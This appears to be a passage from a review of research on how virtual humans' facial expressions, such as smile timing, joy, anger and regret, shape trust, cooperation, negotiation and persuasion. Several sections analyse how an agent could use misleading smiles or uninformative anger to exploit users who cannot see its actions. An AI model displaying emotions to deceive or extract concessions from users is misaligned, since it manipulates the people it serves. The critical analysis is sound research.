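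Smiles can also vary in timing. The onset is the time a smile takes to reach full strength, the apex is how long it stays there, and the offset is how long it takes to fade. An expression can agree or clash with the character's voice and words, and come at a suitable or unsuitable point in the conversation. A human actor can hardly smile and sound neutral at the same time, but software can control each part separately. This lets experimenters test one part at a time, and it lets companies build combinations that people never produce.

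### The timing of a smile

Deliberate smiles tend to appear and fade faster than spontaneous ones. In *Moving Smiles*, Krumhuber and Kappas (2005) tested whether viewers notice this difference, using computer-generated Duchenne smiles in three experiments. Viewers judged smiles more genuine the longer they took to appear and fade, and less genuine the longer they stayed at full strength.

In *Facial Dynamics as Indicators of Trustworthiness and Cooperative Behavior*, Krumhuber, Manstead and colleagues (2007) then asked whether the timing of a smile affects decisions about money. They filmed three women and animated only the mouth region, so that viewers could not judge the smiles by the eyes. Each woman appeared with a neutral face, a smile that came and went slowly, or one that came and went abruptly. Both smiles lasted 4.8 seconds in total. The paper calls the slow smile authentic and the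 abrupt one fake, although both were animated.

In the first experiment, 48 female students watched all three women, each with a different expression, and chose one as a partner for a trust game played with imaginary money. The student started with £5 and could keep it or pass it on. If she passed it on, the experimenters doubled it, and the partner could return £7.50 or keep the whole £10.

The second experiment used real money and assigned each of 90 students a partner, whom they believed to be in another room. They could keep £1 or pass the decision to the partner, who could take £1.25 and leave them 80 pence, or cooperate so that both could end up with £1.20. The percentages in the paper correspond to these numbers of people:

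| | Slow smile | Abrupt smile | Neutral face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset, apex and offset (seconds) | 0.80, 1.88, 2.12 | 0.36, 4.04, 0.40 | none |
| Chose her as partner (of 48) | 29 | 16 | 3 |
| Then passed her the £5 | 26 of 29 | 12 of 16 | 1 of 3 |
| Trusted an assigned partner with real money | 28 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

The second experiment is the stronger of the two because the students did not choose their partners and could lose money, though only 20 pence. The slow smile produced more trust than the abrupt one, but the abrupt smile still produced about twice as much as a neutral face. Krumhuber and colleagues suggest that people expect others to smile when presenting themselves, so a blank face counts against a person. If so, part of the difference comes from the neutral face reducing trust.

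Students who saw the slow smile also rated their partner more trustworthy, and these ratings statistically accounted for the smile's effect on their choices. Students gave most of the ratings after the game, when they already knew what they and their partner had done, but their ratings of genuineness and expected cooperation from before the game gave a similar result.

The partner was a computer program that always cooperated, so its smile did not help predict what it would do. Students who kept their pound because the smile looked false, or because there was no smile, missed a chance to earn more. A person's smile can be evidence of how they will behave. According to the Max Planck Society's *Smiling builds trust*, people whose smiles others rated as genuine were more cooperative on average. An animator can copy the timing of such a smile for any character, whatever the company behind the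 character intends.

The students believed they were playing with a real woman, so these results apply most directly to avatars. Krumhuber's group later repeated the comparison with faces that participants knew were artificial, in *Effects of Dynamic Attributes of Smiles in Human and Synthetic Faces*. Seventy-two people watched three animated women in a simulated job interview. When the interviewer made a mildly amusing remark, one woman smiled slowly, one smiled abruptly, and one stayed neutral. The slow smile had an onset of 0.53 seconds and the abrupt one 0.13 seconds, a sharper contrast than in the trust game.

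Viewers considered the woman with the slow smile more suitable for the job and more likely to get it. They also rated her higher on qualities such as competence and trustworthiness. They did not find her significantly warmer or more likable than the woman with the abrupt smile, though they rated both above the neutral one on these traits. When another 72 people saw real faces with the same smile timings, they rated the slow smile higher on warmth and likability as well.

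Krumhuber and colleagues conclude that people respond similarly to smile timing on synthetic and human faces. The overall pattern supports this, but they ran the two studies separately and did not test whether the effects differed in size. All the faces were female, and viewers only rated the candidates, with nothing at stake.

A smile is also most likely to matter when people see a short clip before a single decision, because they know almost nothing else about their partner. *Facial Regulation During Dyadic Interaction*, a paper on expressions between people, notes that the studies linking smiles to cooperation measured one-off decisions in a separate task. In *Trust or Distrust*, Zhou, Hu and Wang (2023) had people play trust games repeatedly with the same partners. When a partner's expression conflicted with their behavior, people relied on the partner's current behavior. A slow smile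 may therefore help a virtual human most at the start, before users have seen whether its advice is good.

### Smiling while giving advice

When a virtual human gives advice, its voice and its reasons can influence people as well as its expression. Torre, Carrigan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Audio-Visual Smiles on Social Influence*, tested this on visitors to a museum in Dublin. The visitors imagined they had crash-landed on the moon and ranked six objects they had with them, including a rope, a life raft and a tank of milk, by how useful they would be for survival. A realistic male character then proposed a different order and gave a reason for the place of each object, and the visitors ranked the objects again.

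The character always disagreed by the same amount. If a visitor ranked the objects A, B, C, D, E, F, the character proposed E, D, C, B, A, F. Torre and colleagues measured his influence by counting the pairs of objects that his ranking and the visitor's final ranking placed in opposite order. A visitor who ignored the advice scored 10, and one who accepted all of it scored 0.

The researchers recorded an actor speaking with a smile and with a neutral expression, then paired each face with each voice to make four versions of the character. In the first experiment, 597 visitors saw and heard the character. The combination of face and voice had no significant overall effect on how much advice they took. With about 150 people per version, a comparison of two versions had a good chance of detecting a difference of a third of a standard deviation, so a large effect is unlikely but a small one remains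 possible.

In the second experiment, 78 visitors heard only the voice, and smiling again made no overall difference. In the third, 101 visitors saw the face without sound and read the advice as subtitles. They took more advice from the neutral face than from the smiling one, especially if their first ranking had differed widely from the ranking by NASA experts.

So only the face had an overall effect on advice, and only when there was no voice. Its effect was the opposite of what the trust games would suggest. Torre and colleagues think a smile seemed out of place in a disaster, especially because only the visitor was in danger. For that reason, one visitor objected to the character saying "we".

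The face also had more influence than the voice on how positive the character seemed. In a separate online test, 98 people rated short clips. When they could see and hear the character, a smiling face multiplied the odds of a more positive rating by about 18, while a smiling voice left the odds almost unchanged. Both the smiling face and the smiling voice made him seem livelier. A smiling voice made him seem more positive only when people could not see him.

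Visitors in the first experiment gave their highest trust ratings to the character with a smiling face and a neutral voice. He also persuaded them to move their first-ranked object further down the list than the character who smiled in both face and voice did. Perhaps a friendly face with a calm voice suited an emergency. But the researchers looked at each position in the ranking separately only after finding no overall effect, and with so many comparisons one or two significant results could arise by chance.

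Other factors predicted advice-taking more clearly in the first experiment. Visitors followed the character's advice more if they considered him intelligent and knowledgeable, and less if they spoke little English. Their willingness to change their ranking also depended on the object, and those who had put the milk first were especially reluctant to move it down. An expression probably influences people less when they have their own reasons and can judge the character's than when they see a six-second clip of a stranger.

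### Fit with the words and the story

*Embodied Conversational Agents in eHealth* (ter Stal, Jongbloed and Tabak, 2021) also compared a friendly face with friendly words. In the study, 63 people talked about healthy living with a character whose face and text were each either happy or neutral. Overall rapport did not differ significantly between the four combinations (p = .062). When the face was neutral, happy text made the character seem more helpful and the conversation more enjoyable. This fits the findings on sympathetic words from TANDE and Arjmand's robot, but the support is modest because it rests on two significant items from a longer questionnaire.

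Wong's experiment varied whether a character's expressions suited what the user was saying. Thirty-six students in Singapore each watched a Tom and Jerry cartoon and described it to an animated face. They believed the face showed the expressions of another student next door, but a hidden operator chose them. In the appropriate version, the character had a slight smile at rest, laughed when the speaker laughed, and smiled or looked surprised at natural pauses. In the inappropriate version, it had a slight frown, didn't react at about half the points where it could have, and looked sad or puzzled at the others.

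Speakers took longer to tell the story to the inappropriate face (a median of 108 seconds against 67) and used more words (253 against 176). The thesis marks the difference in time as significant, but the two-tailed p value is .099, above the usual threshold. If the difference is real, it is the opposite of what the 2006 Rapport Agent experiment found, where people talked longer to the responsive figure. Wong's most plausible explanation is that a puzzled face made speakers think they had not been clear, so they tried again. Some may also have been translating from another language and added explanations only when the listener looked lost.

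Conversations with the inappropriate face were longer, but speakers who saw the appropriate face were significantly more likely to say that the listener had understood them. About a third of them felt a connection with the listener, while nobody who saw the inappropriate face did. Several speakers said that they stopped paying attention once the face turned negative and concentrated on finishing the story.

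Wong did not include a neutral face, so the experiment cannot show whether suitable expressions helped or unsuitable ones did harm. The character with unsuitable expressions also reacted less often, so the results may partly reflect the amount of feedback. Even so, speakers can recognize a frown at a funny story as a mistake, so a system that misreads the user's emotions could do worse with an expressive face than with a neutral one.

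Making an expression stronger may have little effect when the user is busy listening. Hauck, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-Driven Virtual Patient for Breaking Bad News*, built a virtual patient to help doctors practice telling somebody that they have lung cancer. Seven experienced clinicians had two conversations with it in virtual reality, one with the strength of facial emotion set to 0.6 and one at 1.0, the most the software could show without distorting the face. The average realism score was 5.26 at both settings. The score for how well the patient conveyed emotion was 4.82 at the lower setting and 5.11 at the higher one.

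Only one clinician noticed that the face had changed. Several thought that one patient was more emotional but put this down to the wording and tone of voice, and four said that gestures and posture would add more realism than the face. The wording did differ, because the two conversations used slightly different scripts. Seven people are too few to show that intensity does not matter, and Hauck and colleagues did not measure trust. The interviews suggest that, in an emotional conversation, people judge the patient as a whole and may not separate the face from the rest.

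### Smiles combined with eye contact, movement or behavior

Commercial characters rarely smile without also moving and looking at the user. In *Large Language Model (LLM)-Based Health Coaches in Virtual Reality (VR)*, Sue Lim (2025) compared two coaches that differed in all of these behaviors at once. One coach made eye contact, smiled and moved slightly while listening, and gestured while talking. The other looked slightly downward, showed no expression while listening and kept still. Ten people met each coach for six five-minute sessions, and another ten used a text chatbot.

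People looked at the expressive coach far more than the still one. In the first two sessions, 77 percent of their recorded glances at objects went to the expressive coach, compared with 29 percent for the still coach, and the difference lasted through all six sessions. But people did not report more rapport with the expressive coach. She averaged 5.07 out of 7 and the still coach 5.60, which was not a significant difference. Ratings of social presence were nearly identical, at 2.93 and 2.95 out of 5. With ten people per group, the study was likely to detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, so it leaves the effect on rapport open.

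The design also cannot show why people looked at the expressive coach. People tend to look at a moving figure, and they may look back at somebody who looks at them, so the smile may have contributed nothing. As with TANDE's nods and gestures, the study tested several behaviors together, so developers can learn from it whether the combination works but not which part is responsible. Lim treats gaze as a sign of attentiveness, and people can pay attention to a coach without trusting her.

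*The Influence of Robot Facial Expression and Inclusion Behavior on Rapport* (Yueh, Lin and Lin, 2026) studied facial expression together with how fairly a character treated people. Fifty-three older adults in Taiwan played a turn-taking game with two tabletop robots that had faces on touch screens. An inclusive robot chose the person as the next player 75 percent of the time, while an exclusive one chose the person 25 percent of the time and usually chose the other robot. One robot looked happy, and the other had furrowed brows, a wrinkled nose and a raised upper lip.

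Happy robots scored slightly higher than unhappy ones for rapport (4.08 against 3.82 out of 5) and trust (4.79 against 4.61 out of 6). Expression made little difference among inclusive robots, but among exclusive ones the happy robot scored 4.44 for rapport and 5.13 for trust, against 3.77 and 4.66 for the unhappy one. If this result is right, it is troubling, because it means that a cheerful expression can increase trust in a character that mostly ignores the person in front of it.

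A simpler explanation is that one group of participants may have rated robots more generously. Each person met only two of the four robots. One group met the happy exclusive robot and the unhappy inclusive one, and the other group met the remaining two. The first group gave its robots an average rapport score of 4.16, compared with about 3.76 in the second. It had also scored higher on acceptance of robots before the game (36.12 against 34.04 out of 40). This design cannot distinguish an interaction between expression and behavior from a difference between the groups. To separate the two explanations, each person would have to meet either all four robots or only one.

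The main game also had no neutral robot, so the happy face may only have avoided the harm done by an unpleasant one. The robots were physical, stood about 35 centimeters tall, and shared a table with the players. The experiment supports the idea that a simple face on a screen can affect trust ratings. It cannot show how large the effect would be for a virtual human on a phone, which does not share the user's space but may have a far more detailed face.

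### Changing a smile without anyone noticing

Software that draws a person's face can also change their expression before someone else sees it. *Let the Avatar Brighten Your Smile* (Oh, Bailenson and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated this with pairs of strangers who talked through cartoon-like avatars. A depth camera tracked each person's face, and software copied its movements to their avatar. In one condition, the software multiplied the strength of every smile by 1.5. People saw only their partner's avatar, so they could not tell that their own smile had been altered.

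The 145 people in the analysis played a guessing game and then got to know each other. Those whose avatars showed enhanced smiles reported more positive feelings than those whose avatars showed their real smiles (2.95 against 2.57 out of 5) and more social presence (4.95 against 4.50 out of 7). They did not like their partner significantly more (p = .06) or choose to spend significantly more time talking through the avatars before meeting in person.

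More than 90 percent of participants did not detect the manipulation. They noticed the smiles, since they agreed more strongly that their partner's avatar had smiled, but they had no reason to think that the software had enhanced them. The researchers checked for suspicion by asking what participants thought the study was about, but a direct question about altered faces might have revealed more doubts. They removed the four people who seemed to have guessed, so the results describe only those who had not.

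The experiment shows that whoever runs the software can change how a conversation feels while each person attributes the change to the other. It does not show that people trust an AI character more when it smiles more, because the participants were real people talking to each other and Oh and colleagues did not measure trust. Enhancing an avatar's smile misrepresents a real person's expression. An AI agent has no original smile to compare with, so users are even less likely to discover that a company has increased its warmth.

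### The uncanny valley

Oh and colleagues chose cartoon-like avatars partly to avoid the uncanny valley. The roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970 that people feel more affinity for a robot as it looks more human, but that this affinity suddenly gives way to unease when the robot looks almost human. Affinity recovers only at full human likeness. Mori expected movement to deepen the drop. If he was right, a more realistic face could make a virtual human less appealing unless its expressions also improve.

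Some evidence fits this idea. Oh and colleagues cite research in which people found exaggerated expressions odder on a real human face than on a sketched one. In Torre's face-only experiment, visitors who found the character eerie tended to take less of his advice. The association was even weaker among the 597 visitors who also heard him, and neither result reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. Visitors rated his eeriness after deciding whether to follow his advice, so some may have found him eerie because they had already rejected it.

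Other findings fit the uncanny valley less well. A common explanation of the unease is that some of a character's features seem human while others do not match. The character with a smiling face and a neutral voice had this kind of mismatch, but visitors found him more appealing than the one who smiled in both, and Torre and colleagues report no difference in eeriness. Visitors found him unattractive in every version, and some complained that he was bald, so dislike of a realistic character is not necessarily a sign of the uncanny valley.

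In the job interview studies, slow smiles helped both simple animated faces and real ones, so expressions can work at either end of the range of realism. These results don't cover the nearly human faces in between. A proper test would put the same expressions on faces ranging from cartoon to photographic and measure what people risk or accept on each character's word. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* found no such measurement in a live interaction, so the claim that eeriness makes people rely less on a virtual human remains largely untested.

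Designers who want to avoid the risk can use a stylized face, and they may lose little by doing so. Oh and colleagues included a third group whose avatars had a fixed slight smile and a mouth that only opened and closed. People found this kind of avatar's movements less realistic than those of an avatar that reproduced their partner's actual expressions, but they reported about as much positive feeling, liking and social presence with it, and stayed in the conversation about as long.

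## What people infer about an agent's intentions from its emotions

The students in Krumhuber's trust games saw their partner smile before anything had happened, so the smile could only suggest what sort of person the partner was. Once two people are dealing with each other, an expression is usually a reaction to some event, and the viewer can infer what the other person wants from whether they seem pleased or sorry about it. A partner who smiles when a deal works out for both sides seems to want such deals, while the same smile after cheating suggests the opposite.

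### Catching a feeling and inferring a goal

An expression can change a viewer's decision in two main ways. The viewer may catch the feeling. People tend to copy the expressions they see, and copying a smile may lift their mood, which may make them more generous. The viewer may instead infer from the expression what the other person wants, without feeling anything in particular.

Gratch and de Melo (2019), in *Inferring Intentions from Emotion Expressions in Social Decision Making*, explain the inference with appraisal theory, which holds that emotions arise when people judge events against their goals. An event that helps a person's goals brings joy, and one that harms them brings sadness. If somebody else is to blame for the harm, the person feels anger; if the person is to blame, the result is regret or guilt. An expression therefore has a history. An event occurs, the person appraises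 it, the appraisal produces an emotion, and the emotion shows on the face. An observer who knows the event and sees the face can work backwards, which psychologists call reverse appraisal:

appraisal: (event, goals) → emotion

reverse appraisal: (event, emotion) → goals

Suppose two business partners have both kept an agreement and one of them smiles. The other infers that she likes the outcome, then that she wants the agreement to last, and so that she will probably keep it next time. If she looks regretful instead, he infers that she dislikes the outcome and blames herself for it, presumably because she missed a chance to cheat.

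Reverse appraisal is a theory of how observers interpret emotions. As Gratch and de Melo point out, it could be right even if appraisal theory is wrong about where emotions come from, since observers need only believe that emotions work as appraisal theory describes. It can therefore apply to a virtual human whose face follows a script, with viewers inferring a goal even if nothing in the software corresponds to it.

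Other people's reactions can also change how someone judges an event. Gratch and de Melo cite a study in which students reacted more angrily to a poor grade when other students were angry about it, and more sadly when the others were sad. This process, called social appraisal, shapes the viewer's own feelings, whereas reverse appraisal leads to a belief about someone else.

### Five experiments on reverse appraisal

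Most tests of the idea use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. De Melo, Carnevale and colleagues ran five experiments with this game in *Reading People’s Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making*.

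In the first study, 40 people played 25 rounds against an animated character called Ethan, for points that improved their chances in a $100 lottery. Ethan defected in the first round and then copied the player's previous choice. For some players, he smiled after mutual cooperation and looked regretful after exploiting them (defecting while they cooperated). For the others, he smiled after exploiting them and looked regretful after mutual cooperation. Players cooperated in 44.6 percent of rounds with the first Ethan and 23.8 percent with the second, although both used the same strategy and the same set of expressions.

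The researchers take this as evidence that the same smile can have opposite effects in different contexts. But the smile and the regret switched places together and no group saw a neutral Ethan, so the experiment compares only two whole patterns. The second experiment separated the two emotions. In it, 926 people imagined a first round and its outcome, then saw Ethan react with his face, with a typed statement, with both or not at all. The statement for joy was "I like this outcome", and for regret it was "I do not like this outcome and I blame myself for it". People then rated from 1 to 7 how likely he was to cooperate in the next round.

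| Outcome and reaction | Face only | Text only | Both | No reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated, joy | 4.93 | 4.68 | 4.50 | 3.70 |
| Both cooperated, regret | 2.90 | 2.44 | 2.65 | 3.98 |
| Ethan exploited the player, joy | 2.67 | 2.98 | 2.86 | 2.91 |
| Ethan exploited the player, regret | 4.63 | 5.02 | 5.16 | 3.21 |

Regret lowered expectations of cooperation after mutual cooperation but raised them after exploitation. Joy raised expectations after mutual cooperation but made no difference after exploitation, perhaps because people already assume that someone who has just exploited them is pleased about it.

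Typed statements worked about as well as facial expressions, so copying the agent's face cannot be the whole explanation. A chatbot without a face could therefore have the same influence by saying how it regards what the user just did.

The other three experiments tested the steps in between. In the third, 145 students played 15 rounds against a character who showed a single emotion after a single kind of outcome. Before each new decision, they said how well they thought the outcome had suited him and whom they thought he blamed. Statistically, a smile after mutual cooperation affected their choices through the belief that the outcome suited him, and regret after exploitation affected them through the belief that he blamed himself. The fourth, with 1,256 people, combined every outcome with joy, sadness, anger, regret or a neutral face. Averaged over the outcomes, the expression had no significant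 effect on how much cooperation people expected, but particular combinations did. For instance, a smile after mutual defection lowered expectations. The fifth, with 426 people, replaced the faces with typed statements, and the results were similar.

The earlier *Reverse appraisal* (de Melo, Gratch and colleagues, 2012) found a different result for the smile. A smile after exploitation lowered expected cooperation (2.37, against 3.11 for a neutral face), and a smile after mutual defection made no difference. Each participant watched several characters react to the same outcome, which made the characters easier to compare. Both papers found that a smile after mutual cooperation raises expected cooperation, but they disagree about which bad outcome makes a smile lower it.

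The experiments are less convincing about the role of participants' own feelings. De Melo and colleagues argue that their results exclude caught emotions as an explanation in many of the combinations, but they never asked participants how they felt. A reversal with context does not rule out feelings either, because feelings can also reverse. Gratch and de Melo describe research in which people's bodies showed signs of sharing a smile in a cooperative setting and of the opposite reaction in a competitive one. Asking students about Ethan's goals before every decision may also have made them think about goals more than they otherwise would.

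### How far one smile should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives the change in belief that a piece of evidence justifies. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a user thinks it equally likely that an agent is cooperative or competitive. After mutual cooperation, a cooperative agent smiles with probability 0.8 and a competitive one with probability 0.3. The two have just cooperated, and the agent smiles. Then

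P(cooperative | smile) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73.

If the agent had not smiled, the same calculation would have lowered the belief to 0.22. The smile is informative only because cooperative agents smile more often than competitive ones.

Suppose a designer makes both kinds of agent smile with probability 0.8. The calculation becomes 0.40 / 0.80, so the user's belief that the agent is cooperative should stay at 0.5. But a user who does not know about the change will keep using the old probabilities and arrive at 0.73. After three smiles, treated as independent, this user will be 95 percent sure that the agent is cooperative, even though the smiles are no longer evidence of cooperation. Whether the designer wrongs the user is considered in the discussion of manipulation.

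People are not always so easily misled. In *The Influence of Emotion Expression on Perceptions of Trustworthiness in Negotiation*, Antos, de Melo and colleagues (2011) had people negotiate with several agents and then choose one as a partner in a trust game. Among the agents that showed emotion, people generally preferred those whose expressions had matched their actions. Expressions that added no useful information had little influence on decisions in the negotiation. However, the participants had already seen how each agent behaved, so they could compare its expressions with its actions.

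An agent's actions are often stronger evidence of its intentions than its emotional expressions. If a cooperative agent defects in 10 percent of rounds and a competitive one in 60 percent, a single defection lowers the user's belief that the agent is cooperative from 0.73 to 0.31, well below where it was before the agent smiled.

### Expression and strategy in the prisoner's dilemma

De Melo and Terada (2020), in *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation*, measured how much people rely on a partner's emotional expressions and how much on its choices when they can see both. Their 321 participants played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperated, each got 5 points, and if both defected, each got 3. If only one defected, the defector got 7 and the other player got 2. Participants believed they were playing with other people, but a script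 determined the partner's choices and facial expressions.

Half the scripts were generous. They cooperated in the first round, after every round in which the participant had cooperated, and sometimes after the participant had defected. The other half were extortionate, defecting in the first round and after every defection by the participant. They cooperated 69.2 percent of the time after mutual cooperation and 53.8 percent of the time after exploiting the participant, just often enough to make cooperating with them worthwhile. Each script came with either the cooperative or the competitive pattern of smiles and regret from the Ethan experiments.

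The agent's strategy affected cooperation far more than its emotional expressions did. A generous strategy raised the cooperation rate by about 31 percentage points, while cooperative expressions raised it by about 10. Partial eta squared, the share of variation in cooperation that a factor explains after setting aside the variation explained by other factors, was 0.225 for strategy and 0.024 for emotional expression.

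De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, report similar figures for human players (0.183 for strategy and 0.015 for emotion) in a version of the game that also gave the partner a reputation. They also had AI models play the same game and showed them pictures of the partner's face. The expressions influenced the older models too, and affected Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.114) considerably more than they affected people.

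In the 2020 experiment, cooperative expressions increased cooperation with the generous partner (p = .003) but had no detectable effect with the extortionate one (p = .447). Participants also found cooperative expressions less genuine when they came from an extortionist. De Melo and Terada conclude that expressions stop working for highly competitive players.

The data support this only weakly. The conventional test of whether expressions mattered more with one strategy than with the other did not reach significance (p = .068). De Melo and Terada also report a significant contrast (p < .001), but it tests whether people cooperated most with the generous partner who looked cooperative, and the large effect of strategy alone could produce most of that result. With about 77 people in each extortion group, the study could easily have missed an effect smaller than the one it found for generous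 partners.

### Exploitation when the user cannot see what the agent does

In this game, an agent can gain points with a misleading smile. If both sides defect, each gets 3 points. If the smile persuades a user who would have defected to cooperate, and the agent still defects, the agent gets 7 points and the user gets 2.

The damage this does over 20 rounds depends on whether the user sees the result of each round. Suppose the agent always defects. A user who cooperates once, sees the result and defects from then on finishes with 2 + 19 × 3 = 59 points, one fewer than by defecting throughout, and the agent gets 64. A user who learns the results only at the end, and keeps cooperating because the agent keeps smiling, finishes with 40 points, and the agent gets 140.

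An extortionist is a subtler opponent than one who always defects. Against a participant who always cooperates, De Melo and Terada's extortionist would cooperate in 7 of every 11 rounds in the long run. The participant would average (7 × 5 + 4 × 2) / 11 ≈ 3.9 points a round and the extortionist (7 × 5 + 4 × 7) / 11 ≈ 5.7. Both would do better than the 3 points they would get if both defected, but the extortionist would gain three times as much. People who refuse to cooperate deny the extortionist this gain but also give up some points themselves, so suspicion is not simply self-protection here.

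People also need some evidence to suspect an agent of exploiting them. De Melo and Terada used the same animated expressions for both strategies, so participants who found the extortionist's smiles less genuine must have been judging by its choices. They saw the outcome of each round before the face, and the first outcome included a defection. A user who asks a virtual human which pension to choose may not learn for decades whether the advice was good, and may never learn whether a commission influenced it. Nothing in the experiment suggests that such a user could tell an exploitative agent from a helpful one by its face.

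The experiment did not hide any outcomes, so this remains an inference from its design. Researchers could test it by showing participants the partner's expression after each round and revealing the points only at the end. If people need to see what extortionists do to resist them, expressions in this test should have the same effect whatever strategy the partner uses.

Being persuaded to cooperate can benefit the user. A user who always cooperates with the generous script earns 5 points a round, compared with about 4.2 in the long run for one who always defects. A smile that encourages cooperation with this partner leaves the user better off because it matches what the partner will do.

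### Anger, joy and guilt in negotiation

In a negotiation, people use the other party's emotions to judge how much it will insist on. Anger at an offer suggests that the other party has high demands and may walk away, so people concede. Joy suggests that the other party would have settled for less, so people hold firm.

De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch tested this in *The Effect of Expression of Anger and Happiness in Computer Agents* on people who knew they were facing a computer. Participants sold mobile phones and bargained over the price, the warranty and the service contract, in a deal worth up to 760 points to them. The agent always made the same six offers. It reacted to three of the participant's offers with anger, happiness or neither, either on its face or in text. By the last round, participants had lowered their demands by an average of 151 points with the angry agent, 100 with the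 neutral one and 48 with the happy one. Only the difference between anger and happiness was statistically significant. Faces and text had similar effects.

The agent's emotion did not depend on what the participant offered. The angry agent reacted angrily to generous and greedy offers alike, so its anger was no evidence of its limits. People still conceded about 100 points more to it than to the happy agent, much like the user in the Bayes example who keeps updating after the designer has made the smile meaningless. The researchers left out 24 of the 150 participants because they had reached a deal before the last round. The agent's emotion may have affected who settled early, which could distort the comparison.

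*The Effect of Virtual Agents' Emotion Displays and Appraisals* (De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch, 2012) added sadness and guilt, this time in an imagined negotiation. The 204 participants read that they had made an opening offer, watched the agent's reaction and said what they would offer next. They conceded 138 points after anger, 126 after guilt, 97 after a neutral face, 77 after sadness and 52 after joy. The difference between joy and anger was statistically significant, and the difference between joy and guilt was a trend.

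The result for guilt was unexpected, because earlier studies had found that people concede less to a guilty opponent, who seems ready to make amends. In this scenario, the agent had done nothing to apologize for, and the researchers suggest that participants took its guilt as a plea for help. But participants rated the guilty face higher for sadness (4.53 out of 7) than for guilt (3.78), so they may have been responding to sadness instead.

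Participants were more willing to negotiate again with the joyful agent than with the angry one (5.63 against 4.32 out of 7). A company that wants customers to return would have a reason to avoid angry agents, even if anger brings better terms in a single negotiation. The evidence that anger wins concessions is also rather narrow. *Interpersonal Effects of Emotions in Morally charged Negotiations* points out that most of it comes from bargaining over matters such as price, which have no moral or sentimental significance for the negotiators.

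### A drawn mouth in the ultimatum game

A simple drawing of a face can affect how people divide money. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the split is rejected, neither gets anything. In *Emotional Expression in Simple Line Drawings of a Robot's Face* (Terada and Takeuchi, 2017), 26 students proposed how to split 100 points, worth about $10, with a small robot whose head was a monitor showing a simple line drawing of a face. Half the students saw the corners of the mouth rise as they moved a slider towards a more generous offer and fall as they moved it back, with a one-second delay. These students offered 51.6 points on average, compared with 38.7 from students who saw a mouth that did not move.

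Ten of the 13 students with the moving mouth realized a program was controlling it. In a second study, students believed the face showed the reactions of an acquaintance in another room. Their offers were almost the same as in the first study, at 51.1 points with the moving mouth and 40.2 with the still one. The face was hardly realistic, so the effect must have come mainly from how the mouth responded to the slider.

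Both routes of influence can explain this. The students may have felt bad about making the face look sad, or they may have inferred that an unhappy responder would reject the offer. Terada and Takeuchi acknowledge that some students may also simply have adjusted the slider until the face looked neutral, since the mouth was a straight line at exactly 50 points. This explanation would be right if changing the face so that the mouth was straight at 30 points made the average offer fall towards 30.

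### Believing that a person controls the face

Many of these results come from people who thought, or could have thought, that a human was behind the expressions. In the Ethan experiments, the character had a name and the instructions did not make clear whether he was a human or a program. De Melo, Gratch and Carnevale varied this belief in *The Effect of Agency on the Impact of Emotion Expressions*, telling some participants that the character was a computer program and others that it was another participant's avatar. A program controlled it in every case.

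| | Told it was a program | Told it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate, cooperative expressions | 64% | 73% |
| Cooperation rate, competitive expressions | 54% | 55% |
| Points conceded, angry face | 167 | 287 |
| Points conceded, neutral face | 157 | 102 |

In both the prisoner's dilemma and the negotiation, the expressions had a significant effect only on people who believed they were facing a person. The researchers conclude that emotional expressions influence decisions more when people attribute a mind to the character.

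The evidence for this is stronger in the negotiation than in the dilemma. Anger gained about 10 points from people who believed they were facing a program and 185 from people who believed they were facing a person. Judging by the published statistics, the difference between these effects is about 2.4 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation), so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In the dilemma, the corresponding difference is 8 percentage points, only about 0.7 times its standard error. The belief may matter little there, or the study of 84 people may have been too small to detect its effect.

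A face can still influence people who know that a program controls it, as the phone negotiation and the drawn mouth both show. The researchers attributed the weaker effects to people's suspicion at the time that machines had no minds worth trying to understand. People who are used to talking with language models may be less suspicious, so the experiments are worth repeating with current systems.

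Expressions can help repair cooperation between people. Oudah and Wooders (2026), in *Real-time Facial Communication Restores Cooperation After Defection in Social Dilemmas*, had pairs play at least 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Cameras tracked their faces, and in one condition each player saw a simple avatar showing the other's strongest current emotion. The avatars multiplied the odds of cooperating by about 1.6. Players cooperated about equally often with and without avatars after a round in which either player had cooperated, but those with avatars were more likely to return to cooperation after a defection. Past choices predicted cooperation better than any expression did.

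Oudah and Wooders suggest that players forgave a defector who looked sorry. But in the avatar condition, players also knew that their own reactions were visible to the other person, and this alone may have made them behave better. The expressions came from real players, so a sad face after a defection could be evidence of regret, whereas a software agent can show the same face after every defection and keep defecting.

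Players can also exploit an opponent's sincere expressions. Gratch and de Melo describe an experiment in which pairs of players could see but not hear each other over a video link. Smiles predicted that a player would cooperate, and opponents were more likely to defect against players whose faces signaled cooperation.

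## Whether an expressive agent is more persuasive

Games show the effect of an expression clearly because the players have little other information. A virtual human that recommends a product, a medical test or an earlier bedtime also gives reasons, usually in a human-sounding voice. Researchers have studied this persuasion by comparing a character with a text chatbot, an AI presenter with a real person, and an expressive character with a neutral one. Only the last comparison can show what expression adds, because a character also has a voice and a picture that a text chatbot lacks, and an AI presenter, unlike a real person, cannot be held responsible for its advice.

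### A character compared with a text chatbot

*Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026), the largest of these experiments, randomly assigned 576 people in the United States to six groups. Four groups each talked aloud with a different AI figure: a beluga whale, a likeness of the climate activist Greta Thunberg, a likeness of the actress Emma Watson, or an unnamed woman. A fifth group typed to a chatbot with no picture, and the sixth had no conversation. The paper calls the figures avatars, but software alone controlled them.

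Each conversation lasted at least five minutes and was about sustainable consumption, especially packaging. All five AI systems had the same facts but made different appeals. The whale described what was happening to its home, the Thunberg figure appealed to moral consistency, and the Watson figure offered warm encouragement. The unnamed woman and the chatbot had no special persuasive role.

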